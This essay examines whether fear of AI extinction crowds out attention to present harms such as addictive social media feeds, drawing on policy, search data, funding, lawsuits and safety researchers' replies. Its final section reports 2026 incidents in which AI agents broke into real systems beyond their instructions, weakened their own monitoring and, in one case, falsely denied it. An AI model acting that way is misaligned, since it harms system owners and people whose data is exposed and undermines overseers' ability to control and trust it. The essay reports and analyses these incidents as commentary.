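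Grunewald began with policy. He reasoned that Biden's order would have neglected present harms if existential risk had crowded out everything else. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned about such crowding out, called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November, however, three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but weaker than the order's evidence against it, because governments tend to use international summits for global problems.

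He then examined Google searches from January 2022 onwards. General interest in AI could raise searches for both extinction and bias, which would hide any competition between the two. So he used a statistical model to remove this effect and estimate how searches for other topics changed when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation. The table gives five of his fourteen results, all in standard deviations.

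| Search topic | Estimated effect of existential risk | 95% interval | Change in searches after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to +0.30 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |

Of the fourteen topics, the estimate was clearly negative for copyright and AI ethics and clearly positive for the Algorithmic Justice League and the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype. The estimates for the other ten were indistinguishable from zero. Searches for copyright and AI ethics still rose, presumably because something else increased interest in them by more than the estimated decrease.

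Grunewald rightly calls this weak evidence. The model assumes that only general interest in AI affects interest in both existential risk and the other topic. In the summer of 2023, several writers sued AI companies over copyright just as interest in extinction was fading. A coincidence like that could produce a negative estimate even if neither topic affected the other. "Copyright" also covers much that is unrelated to AI.

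The evidence from followers and grants was similar. Critics who focused on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the wave of extinction stories as before it, and Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Bender each had a sudden jump at about that time. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, about 65% more per year.

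On 1 November 2023 ten American philanthropies also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety, so one donor had given more to safety than these ten together had promised for present harms. Critics can fairly complain about that imbalance, but it isn't evidence that AI safety crowded out their funding, since their main funders were not giving them less.

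Grunewald's last comparison was with environmentalism. Defenders of AI safety often claim that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing. Grunewald wasn't convinced, because air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and comes from many of the same emissions as climate change, yet gets much less attention. Perhaps climate campaigners should be accused of distracting from air pollution. But rich countries mostly got air pollution under control before they started to worry about the climate, and it has remained a concern in poor countries.

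None of the fourteen search topics was about recommender systems, compulsive use or feeds, and the grants went mostly to groups that work on biased software. This evidence is therefore only indirectly relevant to the woman with the phone. Campaigners against her video app may not have benefited in 2023, even if the Algorithmic Justice League did.

### A critic who changed his mind

In 2025, after Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments, Narayanan wrote that he "was wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an article on LessWrong, quotes his statement in full.

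Narayanan separated two versions of the worry. One concerns individuals' opinions, which the experiments had tested. The other concerns the coalitions of advocates who influence policy, and he thought the evidence contradicted that version too. He wrote that since Biden's order, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. He had no obvious reason to concede this, since he doesn't believe in the usual picture of superintelligence. But his statement lists no cases beyond the order, so it is the judgement of a well-placed observer rather than a study.

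In 2025 some Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. AI safety groups objected because the ban would have blocked laws on catastrophic risk, and child safety campaigners objected because it might have blocked laws on feeds and chatbots. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had co-written a bill on children's online safety, agreed to a compromise and then abandoned it over its effect on children. Largely because of such concerns about children, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban, which was the result the AI safety groups wanted.

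*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that the harm runs in the opposite direction. According to the article, many American officials dislike the AI ethics community's causes so much that the word "safety" now puts them off, although they will listen to the case about extinction once someone explains it. This is one person's impression of Washington, but crowding out could go either way, and Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion covers only one direction. One commenter on the article noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained about smaller, present-day issues derailing the effort to stop AI from killing everyone.

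### Platforms in parliament and in court

The years after 2023 were unusually busy for platform law, which suggests that fear of future AI did not draw governments away from platforms.

Britain's Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, six days before the AI Safety Summit opened. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law restricting addictive feeds for children, nine days before he vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk. That November, Australia's parliament took about a week to pass a law setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts.

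The Australian law took effect in December 2025, and its early results are modest. *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the online safety regulator's finding that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most children who had accounts before the ban kept them or opened new ones. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a study that found 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds still using social media six months after the ban began.

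The government responded by planning to double the maximum fine for platforms to 99 million Australian dollars, and the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Holt (2026) notes in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that the regulator found no significant change in chatbot use, though one might have expected children to replace their feeds with chatbots.

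In the United States, the main action against social media companies was in the courts. Bansal's *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (2026) reports that a federal court had gathered thousands of cases since 2022 from people who accused the companies of designing their apps to keep children hooked. In a separate Los Angeles case, a jury decided on 25 March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who saw this verdict and one in New Mexico the day before as the end of the industry's freedom to harm children.

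The Los Angeles verdict was for $6 million, very little for companies of this size. A judge refused to overturn it (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)).

Four states then opened a trial against Meta in Oakland on 18 August. It was due to last six to eight weeks but ended after eight days, on 26 August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child safety measures to settle the claims of 47 states (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) gives the slightly lower figure from court records, and the "up to" means that the final amount could be smaller. *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement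 in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026) calls the changes to Instagram and Facebook sweeping.

The settlement partly supports AlgorithmWatch's point about incentives, because it shows how much liability for present harms can cost a company. But it also shows that years of talk about extinction didn't protect Meta from that liability.

California is the most useful place to compare the two kinds of law, because Governor Newsom signed both within a fortnight. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. On 13 October he signed SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, programs designed to keep up a humanlike relationship with the user. Their operators must have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and must regularly remind children that they are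 talking to software and should take a break. The same day he signed a law requiring social media platforms to show children health warnings from 2027.

SB 53, which covers future dangers from AI, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while SB 243, which covers present harms, lets injured users sue. So in California, at least, the law on future dangers did not come with weaker rules on present harms.

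Congress did less about platforms. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it before the session ended. House leaders objected that it might restrict free speech, an old problem in platform law that has nothing to do with superintelligence. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who co-wrote the bill with Blackburn, introduced two more with Senator Josh Hawley in the autumn of 2025. One would have the government test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control, and the other would keep AI companions away from children. Blumenthal's interest in one danger from technology seems to have led him to others, even though a senator's time is limited.

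### Whether regulation would have moved faster

Most of this activity started before 2023. The British government published its plans for the Online Safety Act in 2019, and the number of American lawsuits began to grow in 2022. Judges also can't drop a case just because public attention has shifted. If fear of AI did any damage in 2023, it probably did so more by preventing new bills and investigations than by affecting the laws and verdicts that followed.

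Platform regulation didn't slow down, but it might have sped up even more without the fear of AI. One way to estimate this is to compare places where existential risk from AI became a political issue with similar places where it didn't.

For example, suppose that ten states debated bills on catastrophic AI risk and ten similar states didn't. In the states that debated them, the number of platform laws rose from 10 a year to 14. In the others, it rose from 10 to 18. The estimated effect of the debate would be

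(14 − 10) − (18 − 10) = −4

or four platform laws lost each year, even though the number rose everywhere. If the other states had gone only from 10 to 12, the estimate would be a gain of two.

Similar states are hard to find. Many technology companies are based in California, so it debates more AI bills and passes more platform laws than most states. A simple comparison between states would therefore make it look as if AI bills help platform bills pass. Researchers would need to know how quickly each state was already passing platform laws before 2023, and a dozen years of data would be better than three.

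Counting laws could also miss a loss of attention to present harms. Australia shows that a law can be strict on paper while most children carry on as before, and enforcement takes investigators, engineers and lawyers. If a government moved its best technical staff from a platform regulator to an AI institute, the number of laws would stay the same but platforms would get less scrutiny. Budgets, staff lists and the hours committees spend on each subject would show whether this has happened. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

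The same method could work for newspapers. Researchers could count front-page stories about platforms in the weeks before and after the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, then check which topics lost coverage. If stories about platforms fell while those about property or health stayed level, that would be evidence for the critics.

### Whether alarm about social media moved to AI

Some critics think the fear of platforms was itself exaggerated and the people who spread it have simply moved on to AI. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* made this case in 2023 against Tristan Harris, Yuval Noah Harari, the investor Roger McNamee and the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, all of whom signed the open letter calling for a pause. According to the article, the fear of extinction had made worries about social media feeds seem quaint, so people who had built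 careers on those worries changed their message to compete.

Its best criticism is of a statistic used by Harris and Harari. They had asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half its engineers say there is a 10% chance of a crash, because half of AI researchers supposedly gave the same odds of human extinction. The figure came from a survey that contacted 4,271 experts, only about 3% of whom answered the relevant question. A later and much larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues found a median of 5%, so the original figure was too high, but the worry was real.

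The claim that alarm about social media was overblown is harder to assess. The experiments on feeds and on leaving Facebook mostly found small average effects, which is hard to reconcile with Haugen's prediction of 10 million deaths from social media. Juries have since found that platforms harmed particular children, but a few people can be seriously harmed even when the average effect is small. A settlement isn't a scientific finding, since a company may pay to avoid the risk of losing. If platforms do less harm than campaigners say, losing some attention to AI would matter less, and the argument against fearing future AI would be much weaker.

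The Daily Beast's account also creates an unexpected problem for defenders of AI safety. If Harris used to spend his week on feeds and now spends it on AI, concern about future AI has drawn away one of the platforms' best-known critics, a distraction that surveys of the public can't detect. His case also hardly fits the usual story that people who fear AI are hiding a fear of platforms from themselves, because he spoke constantly about what platforms do for years before he warned about AI.

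Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, argues that the fear of AI has a much older source. He compares the usual story of superintelligence with Jewish and Christian prophecies in which a corrupt world goes through a time of trials before some people reach paradise. He also cites a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. He concludes that warnings about AI are more interesting as a sign of "repressed ancient anxieties" than as a guide to policy, and that the dream of a digital heaven hides present harms such as faulty facial recognition. The failed predictions are a reason for caution about new ones, but they can't establish whether a particular technology is dangerous. If the fear is as old as Thelot thinks, social media can't have been its original cause.

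Researchers could check whether Harris and his colleagues moved away from platforms when they took up AI. The Center for Humane Technology, which he co-founded, has published reports, podcasts and testimony on both subjects. Counting these by year and comparing the center's spending on each subject would show whether its AI work replaced its platform work or was added to it.

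## How AI safety researchers have answered

After ten years, AI safety researchers still disagree about how to answer critics like Cegłowski. Some deny that worrying about future AI competes with worrying about existing platforms. Others accept that it does and argue that preventing extinction should take priority, and a few say that the critics are the ones causing a distraction. Still others think the critics are largely right about platforms and have tried to get their own field to work on the harms platforms cause.

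### Denying that the worries compete

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, wrote the LessWrong article that quoted Narayanan's change of mind. He thinks people often use the distraction charge as a weapon, because it makes anyone who keeps talking about extinction look like an enemy of people hurt by biased software. He also thinks that explaining a new danger of AI will rarely make people less worried about the old ones.

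Mowshowitz allows some exceptions. Political attention is limited, and a campaigner who lists five dangers may find that opponents reply only to the weakest. Some remedies for present harms also work only on today's systems, so money spent on them doesn't reduce the danger from stronger ones. He sees a much sharper conflict within existential risk, where measures that stop one group from seizing control of AI may make it harder to stop AI from escaping everyone's control. But he thinks most measures against everyday harms either reduce the risk of extinction or don't affect it.

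He relied on the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi but read too much into them. He thought they clearly showed that reading about extinction makes people more worried about present harms. The first experiment found this, but the later two didn't confirm it.

In 2021, Scott Alexander defended AI safety against the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had written in the Washington Post that people should fear what AI already is, not what it might become. Acemoglu's examples included lost jobs, misinformation on social media and the surveillance of Uyghurs in China. Alexander replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that Acemoglu had listed present harms and then told readers to stop worrying about superintelligence, without giving any argument that it would be safe. He added that nobody treats today's wildfires as a reason to dismiss the possibility that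 climate change will cause famine in 2100.

Alexander is right about the logic, but many critics are making a different claim, about where attention goes. Some of his readers suggested that Acemoglu had meant this too, and Alexander answered them the next day in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* As parallels, he said that nobody writes that we should stop worrying about nuclear war and worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead, or that we should forget about future pandemics because people are dying of pneumonia now.

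Economists call two goods complements if having more of one makes people want more of the other, and substitutes if it makes them want less. Alexander applied these terms to worries. He thought that concern about police brutality and concern about police faking evidence were probably complements, and that most unrelated worries hardly affect each other. He found it odd that near-term and long-term AI risk would be the only two worries in the world that are substitutes.

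Many more such pairs may involve trade-offs that nobody complains about. Alexander himself suggested that campaigners have a gentlemen's agreement not to attack each other's causes, and that they make an exception for AI risk because it sounds like science fiction. Air pollution and climate change, which Grunewald compared, may be one such pair.

Alexander's better argument was that critics had nothing to gain by attacking the funding for work on long-term AI risk, because the money would not have gone to research on biased software instead. In 2021 much of it came from donors who specifically wanted to prevent human extinction, and he named the Long-Term Future Fund and Elon Musk. If they had given up on AI, he argued, the fund would have turned to nuclear war or pandemics, and Musk might have chosen an unrelated project.

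AI safety research now receives public as well as private money. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for research on keeping AI under human control and has awarded its first 60 grants. Some of that money comes from companies and charities, but a minister could have given the public share to the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act. The trade-off that Alexander thought unrealistic for private donors is therefore a real choice for a government. Among private funders, EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* announces that a Transformative AI Fund is replacing the old fund. A fund for AI alone is less likely to start funding work on pandemics, though that doesn't mean it would fund work on the harms of video feeds.

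Alexander also admitted that he tends to play down the harms of existing AI, and called this his "personal bad opinions only". He checked Acemoglu's evidence on jobs and found that workplaces exposed to AI hired fewer people for other work, but found no detectable effect across whole occupations or industries. He thought most of the other complaints about AI applied equally to electricity and the printing press, which also helped people spread propaganda and put others out of work. He worried more about superintelligence because it would be a new kind of actor rather than another tool for people to misuse.

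A feed that promotes ragebait fits neither of these descriptions. The software has no plans of its own, and its formula could make users angry even if nobody at X wanted that.

### Arguing that extinction matters more

Someone who accepts that the two causes compete can still reject the critics' conclusion. About 8 billion people are alive today. If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all of them, the expected number of deaths is

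0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

or roughly as many people as died in the Second World War. That doesn't include anyone who would otherwise have been born later. On this view, platforms could be doing serious harm and still deserve less attention than extinction.

The obvious objection is that the 1% is made up. Airlines can estimate the risk of a crash from past flights, but there are no known cases of a species building superintelligence from which to estimate the chance of survival.

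Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that people often have to manage risks without good numbers. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in January 1986 after a freezing night. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure no more than once in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither figure came from a large trial. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals for the booster rockets argued for hours that the launch was too dangerous in the cold. Managers overruled them, a seal failed, and all seven crew members died.

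Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can be fatal, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. He concludes that the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss the risk of extinction. He thinks *Nature* was little short of reckless in dismissing the warnings as fearmongering when it couldn't have had the expertise to rule them out.

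Price notes that commercial airlines have about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and suggests treating that rate as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people is equivalent to 800 expected deaths, which are worth preventing, but a good road safety scheme might prevent more. A risk can therefore exceed Price's limit without deserving more money than the harms of existing platforms. His principle is a strong argument for investigating the risk from AI, but anyone who wants to give that risk priority still needs to show that its probability is closer to 1%.

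A very low bar also leads to a puzzle philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and threatens a harm so enormous that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it seems worth paying to avoid. If tiny probabilities count, anyone with a big enough threat can demand anything. Price accepts this as a reasonable point but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The median of 5% in Grace's survey of AI researchers supports him, whatever one thinks of how they arrived at it.

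A harder objection is that money may not reduce the risk. Research on platforms might do more good than research on extinction, even if extinction is much the bigger problem, because the number of lives a project saves on average is

8 billion × risk of extinction × share of that risk the project removes

In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that doubling the effort on AI risk, then about $10 million a year, would reduce the risk by about 1%. Vendrov and Nixon quote this estimate in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. The table shows how much depends on the estimate if the risk of extinction is 1%.

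| Share of the risk that $10 million removes | Lives saved on average | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800,000 | $12.50 |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.0001% | 80 | $125,000 |

Charities that hand out mosquito nets spend several thousand dollars for each life they save. Research on preventing extinction could save lives for much less money or for more, and nobody has measured which. Efforts to reduce the risk could even have increased it, if OpenAI and Anthropic, which were founded partly out of worry about existential risk, have brought a dangerous technology closer.

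In 2015, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared early work on the safety of human-level AI to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that AI already exists and that researchers have published plenty of work on its safety. They compare waiting to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already in flames. Their survey sorts sceptical arguments by the mistake they think each one makes, so they were unlikely to conclude that a sceptic had a good point. But Littman's objection has become weaker since 2015, because researchers can now experiment on models that do many tasks people once thought required human-level AI.

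Even with perfect estimates, preventing extinction shouldn't automatically get all the money, because the first few researchers on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the thousandth researcher on a popular one. Price wants the same people to work on both short-term and long-term risks, partly because decisions made about AI now will limit the options available later.

### Turning the charge around

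Some people in the AI safety community think smaller issues distract from the large one. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article argued this more fully than Yudkowsky has in his brief complaints.

The commenter noted that Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion covers only whether existential risks distract people from immediate harms. But one group in each experiment read only about immediate harms before rating existential risks, so the data could help to show whether the reverse also happens, at least after a few minutes' reading.

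According to the commenter, the two concerns aren't symmetrical. Many people who fear extinction want companies to stop developing more powerful AI, which would also delay mass unemployment and new tools for dictators. Someone who thinks that bias is the real problem may instead try to remove the bias and then be happy for development to continue. That work could take money and talent away from research on controlling AI, and the system could still be dangerous even if it were perfectly fair.

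This is plausible for harms that future models would cause, but it doesn't work for the harms of existing platforms. If every company stopped training new models tomorrow, the woman's video app would still rank clips as it does now.

The reverse charge has even less data behind it than the original. Its supporters haven't identified grants that went to work on bias instead of extinction risk, or researchers who left extinction risk to work on bias. The commenter conceded that work on present harms would be valuable if AI progress stalled, and that a society in upheaval would struggle to enforce rules against dangerous AI. Telling people that their worries are small also makes it harder to win them over, which the commenter thought mattered more now that the movement needed wide public support.

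### Safety researchers who agree about platforms

In 2019, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon asked effective altruists to treat recommender systems as one of their most important causes. Effective altruists try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many of them fund or work on AI safety. Vendrov and Nixon thought clicks and viewing time were only weakly related to what users care about, and they wanted systems to serve the goals people have when they stop to think. A user might tell the app that she wants to get fit or see more of her friends, and the feed would gradually adjust.

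They estimated the direct benefit from the time people spent on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, which was about 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million years of human life every year. If better recommendations made that time 1% better, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. They guessed that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could bring widespread use of such systems three years closer.

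Taken literally, this means 30 to 150 years of work would gain 3 million years of healthy life, or at least 20,000 for each year a researcher spends on the problem. A return this large is a good reason to distrust the inputs. Vendrov wrote, "I have very low confidence that these numbers mean anything", and the pair estimated about a 30% chance that their model was badly wrong.

Vendrov and Nixon, though allies of the critics, valued work on platforms mostly for what it could do about future AI. They argued that making a feed serve its users requires learning what people value from imperfect feedback and resisting people who try to manipulate the system, and that both problems would also arise with superintelligence. On a feed, researchers can try a solution on millions of people and see quickly whether it works. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that fixing recommender systems would solve between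 1% and 10% of the problem of aligning superintelligence. They scored this indirect benefit 3 points higher than the direct benefit of better platforms on a logarithmic scale, which makes it about thirty times as large.

They also saw how it could backfire. Pleasant feeds that worked as intended might persuade the public that AI in general was under control. A company could use the same tools to increase anger instead of reducing it, and a system that filters out upsetting posts might hide news of a genocide.

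Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want), doubted that recommender systems were a major problem. He checked the four sources that Vendrov and Nixon gave for the harms. Two were news articles, which he ignores on principle. The third was about what users believed Facebook's algorithm was doing, and the fourth was about phones reducing people's mental capacity, an effect that email might cause as much as a feed does. Vendrov came to agree that the evidence for specific harms was weak, and added a note saying so to the original post in 2021.

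Shah also thought that well-meant changes could easily make things worse. A feed trained on people's considered judgments might remove the mindless fun they enjoy, and people might use a feed that takes spoken requests to collect endless proof that the other side is terrible. The re-sorted timelines in Milli and colleagues' study mostly dropped tweets by the other side, which suggests that the worry was sensible. Shah added that anyone whose real aim is to make superintelligence safe should probably work on that directly.

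An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommendations was puzzled by the idea of aligning a recommender with its users and didn't know how anyone would measure it. The engineer said that people surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones. Few users rate what they watch, and most don't want to spend time adjusting settings. Netflix also earns money from subscriptions rather than viewing time, so in theory it does well only if people think the service is worth paying for. Another reader replied that YouTube's suggestions made them spend longer on the site than they wanted, and proposed a simple test of whether users are better off with the recommender than without it.

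*Short term AI alignment as a priority cause*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2020, suggested that a well-designed recommender system could save thousands of lives by directing donors to effective charities, and could help find and treat people with depression.

A later post on the same forum asked whether its readers were "dropping the ball" on recommendation AIs and leaned towards yes. Besides polarisation and the violence in Myanmar, its concerns included important news going unseen. For instance, a major UN climate report got hardly any attention when it came out at about the time the footballer Lionel Messi moved to Paris. The post often linked its concerns to future AI, arguing that badly informed voters choose worse governments, which may soon have to make decisions about superintelligence.

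The post also said that the work made most sense for people who thought superintelligence was more than ten years away, since changing feeds and seeing the benefits to society both take time. Many people in the AI safety community now expect it sooner, so by this reasoning they have less reason to work on platforms than before. The post answered that even someone who expects a 20% chance of catastrophe should care what life is like in the other 80% of cases.

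### What followed from the proposals

This community's best-known attempt to build a better recommender is Tournesol. VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* reports that a team at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, started it as a non-profit, and that the scientist Lê Nguyên Hoang was one of its founders. Volunteers compare YouTube videos on criteria such as reliability and judge which one the site should recommend more. The software turns their answers into scores.

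In the simplest version of the method, each video has a score, and the probability that a volunteer prefers video A to video B is

1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the volunteer should prefer A about 73% of the time. The software finds the scores that best fit each volunteer's comparisons. It then puts everyone's scores on a common scale, since some people judge more harshly than others, and combines them while limiting how much any one person can change the result. Without that limit, someone with a thousand fake accounts could decide what everyone sees.

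Hoang thought this was urgent because, unusually, he believed YouTube's recommender had a high chance of becoming as capable as a human within about ten years, according to *Tournesol YouTube and AI risk*, a LessWrong post from the project's early days. Such a system might make people easier to predict, as Russell feared.

Readers were sceptical. One compared the cost of running GPT-3, then the leading language model, with the few cents that a YouTube advert brings in, and concluded that a recommender that powerful would probably lose money. The same reader added that other rich companies were trying to build human-level AI and YouTube wasn't, so one of those companies would get there first. This prediction has roughly held so far, since the most capable systems have come from companies that set out to build general AI. The post itself argued that Tournesol's data would be useful even if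 Hoang was wrong, because researchers need large records of human judgments to teach any AI what people value.

Tournesol has stayed small. Its Firefox extension has 1,707 listed users, while YouTube has about 2 billion. Its influence on research has been more lasting. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), a paper on combining comparisons with ordinary ratings, cites its work.

The most substantial result came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded and which is one of the best-known academic centres for AI safety. It funded some of the best evidence on the harm that critics accuse AI safety researchers of ignoring. In January 2024 Stray and colleagues offered $60,000 in prizes for new ways to rank social media posts, and expected to spend about $50,000 testing each winner. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* names the centre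 as the funder, and Google's Jigsaw unit helped to pay for two of the five rankings. The challenge became the six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, one of the largest independent tests of alternative feeds.

Two of the rankings reduced hostility between the parties by more than chance would explain. Adding credible news reduced it by 0.044 standard deviations, and demoting insults and outrage reduced it by 0.042. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms designed to shift political attitudes raise serious ethical questions. Vendrov and Nixon had the same concern about companies that can control anger, and it applies even when the intentions are good.

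*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, describes a follow-up project called GreenEarth. Several members of the team are building open-source recommender software for Bluesky, a social network that lets its users choose among feeds made by other people. If it works, someone who wants a calmer feed could pick one without waiting for a large company to change its ranking formula.

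The critics can still object to the difference in funding. The prizes and five tests cost about $310,000 at the advertised prices, while Britain's Alignment Project has about a hundred times as much. This compares two programmes rather than complete budgets, but Vendrov and Nixon's proposal doesn't seem to have led to anything on a similar scale to the Alignment Project.

### Present AI as a cause of future catastrophe

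Some researchers reject the choice between present and future harms because they think the present ones lead to the future ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) borrows the term "existential risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. It means something that might not destroy humanity by itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use nuclear weapons or develop new pathogens.

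They argue that AI could already be such a factor, mainly because it changes who has power and affects whether people can find and trust information. A race between America and China could make both careless about safety, and surveillance gives governments more control over their citizens. Platforms are part of this account because they spread misinformation and because states struggle to regulate them. When Australia planned in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.

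A hypothetical example shows how a small effect could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a pandemic that could kill everyone, and a 1% chance that governments would fail to stop it. The risk of extinction is then 0.1%. If social media feeds made people distrust health advice enough to raise the chance of failure to 1.2%, the risk of extinction would rise to 0.12%. In a population of 8 billion, that increase equals 1.6 million expected deaths.

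This is the scale argument again, now used to support attention to platforms. It has the same weakness, because nobody knows how feeds affect a government's chance of stopping a pandemic. The experiments measured changes of a few points in how people feel about the other party, and estimating an effect on extinction risk from those changes takes a lot of guesswork. Critics who dismiss a 1% chance of disaster from superintelligence as made up can't consistently rely on such estimates. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their idea as a hypothesis and don't try to calculate the size of the effect.

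The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She distinguishes decisive risk, in which a single event such as a takeover by a superintelligence causes the catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up and reinforce each other. In the accumulative case, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken societies until a shock they could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. On this account, some of the harms the AI ethics community studies could be the early stages of an existential catastrophe.

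Kasirzadeh's account gives the two communities a good reason to cooperate, but it's very hard to test. The early years of an accumulative catastrophe might look just like an ordinary bad decade. Societies have recovered from plagues and world wars, and damage counts as existential only if it prevents recovery. A government that used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove might do that. It's less clear how a platform's video feed could, unless it helped such a government gain power.

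### When the hypothetical harm happened

In 2023 critics often called the dangers of future AI "hypothetical". Buolamwini used the word, and a Washington Post article that Price quotes called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". Extinction remains hypothetical, but in 2026 AI systems began to break into other people's computers without anyone telling them to, a danger that had previously appeared only in warnings about the future.

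In June an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks largely by itself, breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses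 four more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October.

A few days later OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

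These incidents resemble the feared future more closely than a ranked feed does, because the agents took a series of steps towards a goal and got around obstacles, while a recommender only scores posts. The weakened monitoring is especially relevant because people who argue that AI poses an existential risk predict that systems will interfere with attempts to control them. But two cases don't establish that the agents were trying to avoid control, and an agent trying only to finish its task might also weaken monitoring.

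Critics who want attention for present harms now have to include unauthorised break-ins by AI. Some work that these critics used to call speculative, such as testing whether agents stay within their instructions, is also ordinary consumer protection for anyone whose medical records are on a government server. Researchers who study loss of control no longer have to rely entirely on thought experiments, which weakens the objection that they are designing safeguards for technology that does not yet exist.

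Much of the critics' case still holds. The known damage was small, and agents that break into a portal are still far from being able to kill everyone. Part of the problem was familiar corporate carelessness. Anthropic's testers connected a model to the internet by mistake, and the Australian government did not learn of a breach of its own system for about three months. Müller and Spielkamp's demand that companies answer for harms that have already happened applies to both cases without any theory of superintelligence.

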